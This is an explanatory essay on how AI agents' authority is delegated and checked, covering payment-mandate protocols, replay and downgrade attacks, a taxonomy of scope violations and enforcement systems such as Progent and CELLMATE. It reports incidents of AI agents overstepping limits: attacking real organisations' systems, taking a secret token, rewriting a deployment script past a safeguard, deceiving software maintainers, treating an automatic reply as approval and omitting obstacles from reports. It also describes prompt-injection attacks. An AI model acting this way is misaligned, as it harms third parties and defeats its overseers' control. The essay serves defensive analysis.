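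Payments are a useful test of mandates because a merchant wants proof of authority before it ships goods, and mistakes cost money. Google introduced AP2 in 2025 to let agents buy things on a user's behalf. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added purchases that the agent completes after the user has left. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions and analyses the security of the second.

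AP2 uses open and closed mandates. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase that the agent hasn't yet found, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase. AP2's own sample is an open mandate for one pair of limited-edition gold trainers, valid for an hour. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate, which names acceptable products and merchants, and an open payment mandate, which limits the payment.
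2. A "trusted surface", a part of the software that no language model controls, shows the terms to the user. If she consents, the software has both mandates signed. Each includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.
3. The user leaves. The agent finds the trainers, and the merchant signs a checkout record with the final basket and price.
4. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain the same hash of the merchant's record, and the agent signs them with its own key.
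5. The merchant compares the checkout mandates with the record it signed. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. A payment processor settles the purchase. The agent receives signed receipts, each tied to the mandate it answers.

If the user is still present when the agent finds the trainers, she approves the closed mandates herself, so the open ones are unnecessary.

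The merchant also needs a reason to believe that the user consented. In one arrangement, the user has a digital credential from an issuer the merchant trusts, and can use it to authorise many different agents. In the other, the agent's provider signs on the user's behalf, and the merchant has to decide whether to trust that provider. The second is easier to set up, but merchants have to assess a growing number of providers.

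The agent shows a merchant only the parts of a mandate that the merchant needs. If the user approves five shops, the shop that makes the sale doesn't have to see the names of the other four.

After a successful purchase, AP2 has the agent reduce what remains of the open mandate, often to nothing. This works for an agent that follows the protocol, but a hijacked one could present the same open mandate to two shops before either learned of the other's sale. The credential provider is better able to catch this because it must approve both payments.

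### What Visa and Mastercard add

A merchant may want to know which agents are trustworthy before they reach the checkout. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, agents sign their web requests, much as in Web Bot Auth, so that the merchant can distinguish an agent in Visa's programme from unknown software. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is designed more to provide evidence after the purchase. It creates a cryptographic record that links the agent's actions to what the user authorised.

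Some of the schemes are further along than others. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2, as a product or a prototype, and Google's published code covers only part of the protocol. According to GLEIF, Visa's protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay have handled agents' payments in production since December 2025. GLEIF describes Verifiable Intent as part of Mastercard's service, but Prakash calls it a proposal. Production use may involve only a few banks and merchants, so GLEIF's account does not show that shops in general accept such payments.

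### Replayed mandates and a single-use repair

A valid mandate can do harm if somebody uses it twice or in the wrong place. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) reports that the AP2 specification before version 0.2 required signatures and expiry times but did not require a service to refuse a mandate it had already accepted. The specification also did not strictly tie the mandate to the intended merchant at the moment of payment.

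Agents routinely retry a request when they receive no answer, so a mandate can be used twice by accident if the first attempt succeeded. An attacker could also copy a mandate from a debugging log and submit it again, or redirect it to another merchant that uses the same payment processor.

Lan and colleagues propose a checkpoint in front of the merchant that adds two tests to the usual ones. It computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares this with a hash in the signed mandate. It then looks up the mandate's nonce, a number the issuer uses only once. If the nonce is new, the checkpoint records it and lets the request through. The lookup and recording are one indivisible operation, so two simultaneous requests with the same mandate can't both succeed.

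In simulation, a checkpoint that tested only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, and the full version stopped all of them. The nonce alone stopped repeated use with the same merchant but not redirection to another, while the context hash alone stopped redirection but not repeated use.

The full check took about 3.7 to 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. Verifying the signature, which any secure system would need to do, took 2.5 milliseconds of this, so the two new tests added about 1.2 milliseconds. The list of used nonces peaked at around 12 megabytes.

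The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the simulation contained exactly the attacks that the two tests exclude by design. The overhead is more informative, although it too comes from simulated traffic. Lan and colleagues also say that the repair requires no change to AP2's mandate format, which seems optimistic, since somebody has to put the nonce and the context hash into the mandate before it is signed.

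The proposed settings accept a mandate for only 60 seconds after its timestamp. That is enough for a closed mandate that the agent signs at the checkout, but not for an open one that the user signed an hour earlier. If the merchant's system crashes just after the checkpoint records the nonce, a customer's legitimate retry will look like a replay. The agent would need either a new closed mandate or a way to find out what happened to the first payment.

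### Attacks that leave every signature valid

Version 0.2 of AP2 added its own defences against replay, and the shared hash now ties both closed mandates to one checkout. Aviv and colleagues looked for remaining threats and listed 48. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment and demonstrated those eight in five attacks on a test system they built.

In one attack, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. Part of the shopping agent is supposed to warn her if the draft mandate goes beyond her request, but a recent change to its prompt has made it too lenient. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent copies these terms into the open payment mandate. The trusted surface displays them with the merchant's explanation, and the user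 approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

The attack works only if several things go wrong, including a mistake in the agent's software and a user who accepts the explanation. But each is plausible, and stronger cryptography wouldn't help. Aviv and colleagues recommend a fixed rule outside the language model that rejects any ceiling above the user's stated limit. They also recommend that the trusted surface show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate doesn't restrict who receives the money.

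Another attack restores the old replay problem by replacing a letter "l" with the digit "1" in the address that identifies the AP2 version. A shopping agent that doesn't compare the address exactly then connects to a service that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the newer protections. The agent can prevent this by requiring an exact match and abandoning the purchase if there isn't one.

A third concerns information sent alongside the mandate. In Google's sample code, the shopping agent fills in an unsigned field about the risk of fraud. A thief with a stolen card can run his own agent and write in this field that the cardholder has already passed an extra security check. A payment company that trusts the field will skip the check. Aviv and colleagues would accept such information only if it is signed and comes from an authorised source.

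These demonstrations show that an implementation can follow AP2's signature rules and still be unsafe. Aviv and colleagues had no complete public deployment to test, so they did not establish that any shop has these faults.

### Mandates from a company officer

The user in AP2's sample buys trainers for herself. When a company's agent pays a supplier, the recipient also has to know whether the person who signed the mandate is authorised to act for the company. Racioppi's format had no separate place for that person, and the World Bank's Eichholtzer considered the link between signer and company weak in existing public systems.

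GLEIF proposes an Agent Mandate Credential, which would extend its existing digital credentials for companies and the people who hold particular roles in them. In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises a treasury agent to exchange currencies up to a set amount during a fixed period. The agent sends its instruction to the payment company with three linked credentials, for the officer's company, the officer's role and the agent's mandate. The payment company checks the chain of credentials, confirms that nobody has withdrawn the mandate and compares the transaction with the mandate's limits.

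The agent's identifier would derive from the officer's, which links each of the agent's actions to a named person. The agent wouldn't need the company's bank credentials, because the payment company keeps them in its own systems.

This is still a proposal with ideas for pilots. GLEIF still has to define the credential's fields, and payment companies would need a common interface for checking it. GLEIF also hasn't decided whether an agent could pass its mandate to a sub-agent or whether each agent would need a separate credential from a person. Separate credentials would avoid long chains of delegation but could require an officer to sign for every short-lived sub-agent.

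A role credential can show that the signer is the chief financial officer without showing that the board lets her approve a currency exchange of this size.

### A check at the moment of payment

Blackburn and colleagues at the identity and payments company ChainIT design their protocol around that missing fact. The company keeps a versioned record of who may act, for what purpose, within what limits and with whose agreement. An agent's mandate refers to this record, and the protocol checks the current version at the "reliance event", their term for the moment when somebody is about to depend on the authority.

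For a payment, the software first applies fixed rules to the current record, the mandate and recent evidence such as a sanctions check. It computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, account, amount and currency. If a person has to approve the payment, the approval applies to that hash, so a later change of bank account invalidates the approval. The software then reserves the amount from the available budget, so two agents that share the budget can't both spend the same money. Finally, it issues a short-lived credential for this one transaction, which the component that sends the payment uses up when sending it.

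Blackburn and colleagues point out that these failures also happen without AI. A finance director can keep using authority that the company has since reduced, and two managers can approve one payment file on screen while the bank receives a different one. Such errors are more urgent when an agent makes them because it can act faster and more often than a director.

ChainIT sells the platform that the protocol describes, and other firms would have to build compatible checks into their payment systems before it could work widely. The check also relies on the company's record, which may be out of date. If the company dismisses the finance director on Friday but doesn't update the record until Monday, her agent can keep making payments over the weekend. The $80 camera could still pass the check too, because its price was within the limit the user had approved.

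## What counts as acting out of scope

An agent can stay in scope and still disappoint its principal, as the $80 camera shows, so the principal's satisfaction is not the test. Even an agent that delivers exactly what the principal hoped for may have gone out of scope. Zhou and Zhang point out that finishing a task doesn't show that an agent kept within its authority, because permission to reach a goal one way doesn't necessarily cover other ways of reaching it.

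### Whose permission, and which limit

Classifying a violation requires knowing whose permission the agent exceeded and which kind of limit it broke. The permission determines who can object: the provider to a breach of the licence, the principal to a breach of the mandate, and a service's owner to a breach of the service permission. The kind of limit determines whether detecting the violation requires a clock, a counter or a list of machines. The table gives variations on the scanning example, with a few extra limits.

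| What was wrong | Licence | Mandate | Service permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A contractor without approval sends prompts through the company's key | A code-review agent presents the scanning agent's mandate | A trainee with no right to scan the payroll server gets the agent to do it |
| Tool | The software calls GPT-6 Cyber, but the company has approval only for GPT-5.6 Cyber | The agent edits firewall rules, which no grant covers | The agent uses a function that the owner of test-b reserves for its own staff |
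| Target | The model plans a test of a rival's server | The agent scans the payroll server | The agent scans a machine whose owner allows no scans |
| Amount | The account sends more model requests than its contract allows | The agent runs a 201st scan | The agent runs ten scans at once where the owner allows two |
| Time | The software uses the model after the company's approval has lapsed | The agent scans test-a in hour 49 | The agent scans test-b during the nightly backup |
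| Purpose | An employee uses the model to prepare a break-in | An engineer uses the scans to look for a colleague's private files | A technician uses maintenance access to copy customer records |
| Joint effect | Several harmless-looking prompts add up to an attack tool | The agent reads customer data, then sends a report that contains it | Many permitted queries to a statistics service together reveal one person's record |

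One action can belong in several cells. If the agent scans a supplier's server without the supplier's consent, it exceeds all three permissions. The company may later welcome the results, but the supplier and the provider can still object.

The bottom row needs a small change to the rule that joins the three permissions, because that rule considers one action at a time. Let *h* be the record of what the agent has done so far, and let *L*(*h*), *M*(*h*) and *S*(*h*) be the actions that each permission covers after that history. Then the next action *a* is in scope exactly when

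*a* ∈ *L*(*h*) ∩ *M*(*h*) ∩ *S*(*h*).

The quota is the simplest example, since a scan of test-a is in *M*(*h*) when *h* contains 199 scans but not when it contains 200. Or suppose the mandate lets the agent read files on test-b and send progress reports to a contractor, but customer data must not leave the company. The agent may read a customer file and send a report, but after reading the file it may not send a report that includes the data.

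If the mandate says nothing about customer data, the company may still feel the limit was obvious. It seems fairer to call this a gap in the mandate than to call the report a breach, because that would let a principal add limits afterwards. The owner of the data may have a rule that settles the matter anyway.

### Error, poor judgement and malice

Whether an action is a scope violation depends on the action and the permissions, not on why the agent did it. If an agent misreads its results and reports a flaw that test-a doesn't have, it has made an error but stayed in scope. If it runs all 200 scans in the first hour and severely slows the machine, it has shown poor judgement, but it has kept to the mandate unless someone set an hourly limit. A malicious action can also be in scope, such as when an engineer starts a permitted scan at a time she hopes will embarrass a colleague.

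The reason still matters, because a company might respond to an honest mistake by correcting a list of machines and to recklessness by withdrawing the model. It also matters for deciding who should pay, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents in April 2026. They add that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent acts outside its mandate.

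A model's motives are hard to establish. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

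Anthropic changed its view partly because of an experiment in which it restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no goals beyond the assigned task. The new account of the motive does not change the classification of the violation, because the attacked organisations had given no permission.

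### A test host that now belongs to someone else

Suppose the company rented test-b from a cloud provider, later gave up the machine and forgot to remove its name from the network directory. The cloud provider then assigns the machine's old address to another customer. The agent looks up "test-b", finds that address and scans the other customer's server.

The scan is out of scope because it lacked service permission. The new owner never agreed to it, and the company couldn't authorise it on the owner's behalf. It also breaks the example's licence, which covers only the company's own systems. The mandate can be read in two ways. It names test-b, so on a literal reading the agent did as instructed and the company is to blame for the old directory entry. On a purposive reading, the mandate covers a particular machine and the name is only a label. The purposive reading is closer to what the director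 meant, but software that compares names can apply only the literal one.

Similar incidents occurred in two sets of security tests. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models broke into a real website during a test by the firm Irregular. The name of the test's fictional target happened to match the site's domain, and a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. That would make the break-in an error, but Anthropic had to withdraw a similar explanation.

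In Anthropic's case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope, because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked the company in four runs. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The attacks were worse than a mix-up, because the model had already noticed the fact that should have made it stop and ask.

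### A principal who authorises what the licence forbids

Next, suppose a client asks the company to scan the client's web server. The client consents in writing, and the director signs a mandate that names the server. The mandate and the service permission both cover the scan, but the licence in the example permits use only on the company's own systems.

Using the restricted model for this job violates the licence, and the director can't waive a term that the provider imposed. The client has no complaint, though, and the company could properly run the same scan with another model. The violation is therefore in the model requests, and someone who examined only the scans wouldn't find it. The company is responsible for it, since its agent followed the mandate.

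Readers may disagree about how much help from the model counts as use. The licence plainly applies if the model chooses what to scan. The case is less clear if an ordinary scanner produces the findings and the model only corrects the spelling in the final report. A strict reader would say the company has still used the model on work for someone else's system, but others would say the restriction covers security work, not proofreading. If the contract's wording doesn't settle the question, the company has to ask the provider.

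### A mandate that omits a necessary step

To scan test-a, the agent must first look up its address in a directory. The mandate doesn't mention the directory, but hardly anyone would call the lookup a violation. Suppose a firewall then blocks the scan, and the agent has enough access to change the firewall's settings. Changing them is just as necessary to the task, but most engineers would be alarmed if the agent did it.

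Whether the mandate covers such a step depends on how one reads it. Racioppi's rule denies whatever no grant covers, so both steps are out of scope unless somebody lists them. This is safe and predictable, but someone has to foresee every lookup. A looser reading includes the steps that any sensible principal would take for granted. Necessity can't be enough to qualify a step under this reading. The step should also rely only on access that the agent received for this task, and it should leave other people's safeguards alone. The lookup meets both conditions, but the firewall change doesn't.

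OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes similar cases from a simulation of its own staff's coding work. In one, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. The model found a secret access token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nobody had given the model permission to take the token.

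In another case, a user explicitly asked for emergency changes to go live from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so the model rewrote the deployment script to allow an exception. This case is harder because the user had authorised the result. If she had the right to suspend the safeguard, one could read her request as permission to do so, but her request couldn't override a safeguard that belonged to another team.

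### An evaluation with the wrong boundaries

In a security evaluation, the evaluator acts as the principal and tells a model what to attack. Sometimes the system the evaluator builds differs from the one it meant to build.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made such a mistake in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. AISI had turned off internet access, so the models could affect only the simulated network. Using the extra access wasn't a violation in any useful sense, because AISI had asked the models to attack that network. The error mainly affects how well the results measure the models' ability.

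The Claude incidents had more serious consequences because the mistake about scope led the models into other people's systems. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, and Anthropic found that none of them stated which systems were in scope. A model could reasonably begin by assuming that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, but that assumption became harder to defend as signs of the real internet accumulated. Even where the assumption was reasonable, the models' actions were out of scope without the affected organisations' permission, which a bad prompt can't supply.

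AISI's live tests in July 2026 differ again because AISI deliberately allowed internet access so the models could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two practice networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

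According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. Open access arguably implied permission to use the internet, but permission to download a tool doesn't extend to deceiving the people who write it, and AISI had no authority to permit that. AISI found that some prompts had wrongly led agents to believe the task had no solution within its limits. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

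Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks entirely unsurprising because AISI had allowed open internet access and switched off the models' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous security work. AISI says it hadn't expected behaviour so severe, but a week before it discovered the incident, it had reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. Whether AISI should have expected the agents' actions affects how much blame it deserves, but not whether those actions were out of scope.

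### Borrowed authority and planted instructions

In the hard cases so far, either the principal or the model made the decisive choice, but a violation can also begin with someone who has no authority over the agent.

An agent acts out of scope if, for example, a trainee gets it to scan the payroll server for her. She makes the agent a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The service permission determines that this is a "wrong user" violation.

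Prompt injection creates a confused deputy through text. The author of a planted page on test-a uses the agent's authority, much as the trainee did. This version is harder to deal with because the company can look up the rights of the trainee's account, but the page's author doesn't appear in the request at all.

An agent needs the results of its scans, so it can't avoid the problem by ignoring everything it reads. Zhou and Zhang therefore separate information that may influence a decision from information that can authorise one. The page on test-a may supply a fact, such as which software the machine runs, and a trusted directory may supply evidence of which address belongs to test-b. Neither can authorise a scan of another machine, because neither represents someone with the authority to permit it.

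Models have become better at resisting planted instructions. The firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, operated computers or used other tools. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who can plant text on many pages can make more than 15 attempts.

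### When the model chooses the means

In AISI's live tests, the agents used deception to try to complete the task, though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. AISI then simulated the situation so it could repeat it safely.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times. In most, the tested model began partway through a difficult security exercise, with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. The instructions listed certain networks as in scope but not the public internet, which the model appeared to have access to. Other language models simulated every reply from the outside world, so no real system was at risk. AISI again switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

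GPT-6 Astra reached the last stage of its attack on an outside software project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The model that wrote the scenarios had received guidance on what was likely to produce this behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. AISI's first results, published in OpenAI's system card earlier in September, were 60 cases in 499 runs, or about 12%. AISI made its simulation more realistic after early tests, which may account for some of the difference.

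AISI also tested whether clearer instructions would help by adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra out of scope. Unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This suggests that the model had often assumed it could do anything the instructions didn't mention, though that can't explain the four remaining runs. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for overreach in coding, saying that models tend to assume an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it.

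Souly and colleagues found that, in the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Even real approval from the operator wouldn't have been enough, because the operator couldn't consent on behalf of the people who ran the outside project.

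The main objection to these results is that GPT-6 Astra may have attacked because it realised the targets weren't real. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the behaviour. But Mythos 5 had also said it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so such statements from a model offer limited reassurance.

The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests but better in OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier but unauthorised target in the surrounding system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The settings differed: OpenAI planted two services inside the test system, while AISI simulated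 a whole internet with people to deceive. A model's record of staying in scope in one setting is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in another.

McMullen describes a real case in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to systems behind a statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, which learned of this only when OpenAI notified it in September. McMullen runs a company that sells security for agents and uses the case to argue that governments should keep their own records. Help Net Security adds that Australia's prime minister confirmed the break-in and that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. The access was out of scope because the agent lacked the service's permission, which doesn't extend to every file just because the portal publishes some. Neither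 account describes the agent's task, so it's unclear whether the agent also exceeded a mandate.

Later that month, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. It was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. A misleading report can hide a scope violation from the principal, though it isn't itself a violation.

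OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its system card, in which OpenAI says the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

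## Checking each request against the mandate

A model's test results are a poor guide to whether an agent will stay in scope, so a company needs to check each action request before it takes effect. An enforcement point can do this by comparing the request with the mandate.

### One scan, from request to record

Take the helper from the delegation example, which may run 20 scans of test-b before noon on Monday. At 10:30 it asks the scanning tool for a scan. An enforcement point in front of the tool could handle the request like this:

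1. It authenticates the helper and confirms that the mandate names the same key.
2. It verifies the chain of three mandates and finds out whether anyone has withdrawn one.
3. It looks up the address behind the name "test-b" and compares it with the company's inventory, in case the name now leads to somebody else's machine.
4. It tests the arguments, for instance that the call doesn't switch on exploit scripts, and reserves one scan from the shared count.
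5. It permits, escalates or denies the call under the mandate's rule.
6. It records the decision and, if the call may run, forwards it to the address from step 3.

If the software forwards a request before recording it and crashes between the two steps, a scan can run without a log entry, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Recording the request first avoids this, though a crash can then leave a log entry for a scan that never ran, which is only a nuisance.

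Mandato, the system Racioppi is building, divides this work between a simple program that intercepts the calls and a separate decision service that checks them against the mandates, withdrawals and counts. If a call needs confirmation, the system sets it aside so that the agent's connection doesn't have to stay open while the engineer decides. Her screen shows the call next to the clause of the mandate that requires her approval.

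### Where to put the check

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server lists the tools it offers and carries out the agent's calls. Mandato runs as a proxy between the agent and the server and passes on the calls it permits. The agent connects to the proxy as if it were the tool server, so neither the agent nor the server needs changes.

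A company could also put the check in other places:

| Place | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's software | Tool calls and their arguments, including calls to built-in tools | Actions by code that doesn't go through the checked functions |
| Tool proxy | Calls to the tools behind the proxy | Built-in tools, and whatever a tool does after it accepts a call |
| Browser | The web requests that the agent's clicks produce | Live connections that use a site's private format, and actions outside the browser |
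| Operating system | The files, network addresses and programs that a tool uses | Whether a permitted connection carries a scan or an exploit test |
| Service | The operation it is about to perform, whichever route the request took | The agent's actions elsewhere, and the mandate if nobody sends it |

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers the same checks in two forms. Developers can add a library to the agent with a few lines of code, and the library also covers built-in tools. Users who can't change the agent can redirect its connections to a proxy, but the proxy doesn't cover built-in tools.

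Agents that operate a browser are harder to check because their actions have no fixed meaning. A click at a certain point on the screen might open an email or delete it. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) forbade an agent to navigate to one website, it reached the site by clicking on a search engine result. Their system, CELLMATE, therefore checks the web requests that clicks produce. On the software-development site GitLab, for example, adding a login key always sends the same kind of request to the same address, wherever the button is.

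Checks in the operating system can stop a tool from connecting to the payroll server, whatever method it uses, but they can't easily distinguish a scan of test-b from an exploit test. The company in the example would do best to combine a proxy that applies the mandate with an operating-system or network rule that blocks connections that bypass the proxy.

### Why the other routes have to be closed

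In security engineering, complete mediation means that every protected operation has to pass a check. Racioppi claims that Mandato achieves this because every tool listing, call and result passes through the proxy. The claim holds only if the tool servers refuse connections from anything but the proxy, which proves its identity through mutual TLS.

Suppose the scanning tool also accepts an old API key that an engineer left in a configuration file. The agent could find the key and call the tool directly, much as GPT-6 Astra took a token from a running service's settings in OpenAI's simulation. The proxy would not block or record the scan, and its log would look complete.

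Even a scanning tool that refuses every caller except the proxy isn't enough if the agent can run its own programs. The agent could write a small scanner and send packets straight to test-b, which isn't an MCP server and doesn't check for the proxy's certificate. The company then needs a network rule that lets only the scanning tool reach the test machines.

A tool can also do more than its name suggests. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and the changes it may make. If an update to the scanning tool began sending results to an outside analysis service, the calls would look the same, but comparing the old and new contracts would show the extra disclosure. For this to work, somebody has to keep the contracts accurate, which is difficult for services whose code outsiders can't inspect.

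### Changes between the check and the action

The directory may change after the enforcement point approves a scan of test-b but before the scanning tool looks up the name, in which case the tool would scan a machine that nobody checked. Forwarding the address instead of the name prevents this, provided the address still belongs to the same machine. Zhou and Zhang describe a stricter system, ZTAC, which identifies the target before the decision and checks again at the moment of use that the operation reaches it.

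Meng and colleagues had a similar problem with a rule that limits purchases to $50. The shopping site displays the total on the page but doesn't include it in the order request, so CELLMATE has to use the last total it read. If the agent raises the quantity and orders at once, CELLMATE may check the old total. For now, they slow the agent down so that the page has time to update. A full solution requires cooperation from the site's operator, and they note that Amazon already disables its checkout button while the total is out of date.

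Some actions take effect long after they are requested. At 11:30 the helper could send the tool a request to run a scan at 14:00, two hours after the helper's mandate ends. A check only on arrival would allow the request. Either the enforcement point must also check the scheduled time, or the tool must check the mandate again before starting the scan. Withdrawing the mandate after the tool has received the request wouldn't cancel the scan by itself, because only the tool can stop it.

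Retries after a lost answer can also be hard to recognise. A service can recognise a retry that carries the same identifier as the original request, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan. It might split one scan into two or use a different tool, and the new requests would have new identifiers. It is safest to count the first scan as used until somebody finds out whether it ran.

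The enforcement point also needs a rule for when it can't reach the decision service. It can fail open, which lets requests through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks them. Mandato fails closed, both in this case and when its information about withdrawals is older than a set limit. As a result, an outage stops legitimate work, and anyone who can block the withdrawal list can stop every agent that depends on it. This is acceptable for the scanning agent because a scan can wait, though the company could make an exception for requests that stop a running scan.

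CELLMATE grants nothing if the user's task is too vague to identify a website. But if the site's list of security-relevant requests is incomplete or wrong, the user has only the protection she already had.

### What three systems blocked

Progent compares each tool call with rules about the tool's name and arguments. It applies the rules that forbid calls before those that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial rules from the user's task and revises them as the agent learns more.

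In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a certain email. At first the agent may only search for that email. It turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the policy model proposes to allow reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles questions of formal logic, compares the old policy *P* with the new one *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

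*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

This change expands the agent's permissions, so someone has to approve it. When the agent later finds the user's Slack name, the policy model restricts posts to that name, and the narrower policy applies immediately. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy model follows this instruction, adding permission to send mail would expand the policy again, and the approver can refuse it. Conseca couldn't write a good policy for this kind of task.

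In CELLMATE, a website's developers publish a list that gives each security-relevant web request a name, such as "PlaceOrder", and write policies for the named actions. A language model picks the policies that the user's task needs, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then allows or blocks each request.

AgentBound (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) confines the MCP servers themselves, many of which run on the user's machine with all of her access rights. A manifest lists the files, network addresses and secrets that a server needs, and the enforcement software denies it everything else. For example, one malicious server presents itself as a Google Maps tool but secretly replaces Google's address with the attacker's. If the manifest listed only Google's address, AgentBound would block the connection to the attacker's.

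| System | Test | Attacks | Effect on useful work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, with tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work | Success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in tasks completed | No figure |
| Progent | ASB, with ten agent scenarios | Success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% | Little change in tasks completed | No figure |
| CELLMATE | Scripted attacks on GitLab | Blocked 12 of 12 | Not measured over whole tasks | 7.25–15% of browsing time |
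| AgentBound | Several malicious MCP servers | Blocked most | 80.9% of generated manifests needed no correction | 0.6 ms on average |

In Progent's main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's output therefore made no difference, and the 1.0% attack success rate mostly measures how well the policy model, GPT-4o, wrote the rules. The first policy, without updates, already reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. With human review the rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would recognise and reject a malicious recipient. The review burden looks modest, since only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions.

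Shi and colleagues also left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue, reasonably, that even a person couldn't detect this if the attacker controls the hotel information. But the omission means the results exclude attacks that cause harm through permitted actions. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB were of a related kind, using malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required.

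CELLMATE's perfect score is weaker evidence than Progent's because the scripts only attempted forbidden actions, such as deleting a project, under a policy that allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues. The test confirms that the extension enforces its rules against a completely hijacked agent, but not that the rules are right. In a separate test on 209 tasks, three language models chose the correct policies in at least 94% of cases in each category. In one of the mistakes, a model granted permission to create a list but not to rename it, which would have stopped the user's task halfway. The delay matters less than the percentage suggests, because it covers only page loading, and an agent normally spends most of its time waiting for the model.

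For AgentBound, Bühler and colleagues collected 296 popular MCP servers and sent 96 automatically generated manifests to the servers' developers. The 80.9% figure comes from the developers who replied. An incorrect manifest could break a working server or give a malicious one too much access.

A low attack rate also doesn't prove that a policy is narrow, because a normal run may never use an excessive permission. Zhou and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to count unused permissions and wrongly blocked plans as well as successful attacks.

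### When earlier actions matter

A check that examines one call at a time can't enforce every limit. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows a purchase under $50, which would let an agent make two separate $49 purchases. CELLMATE can count matching requests and pass the count to the rule, which could then allow only one purchase.

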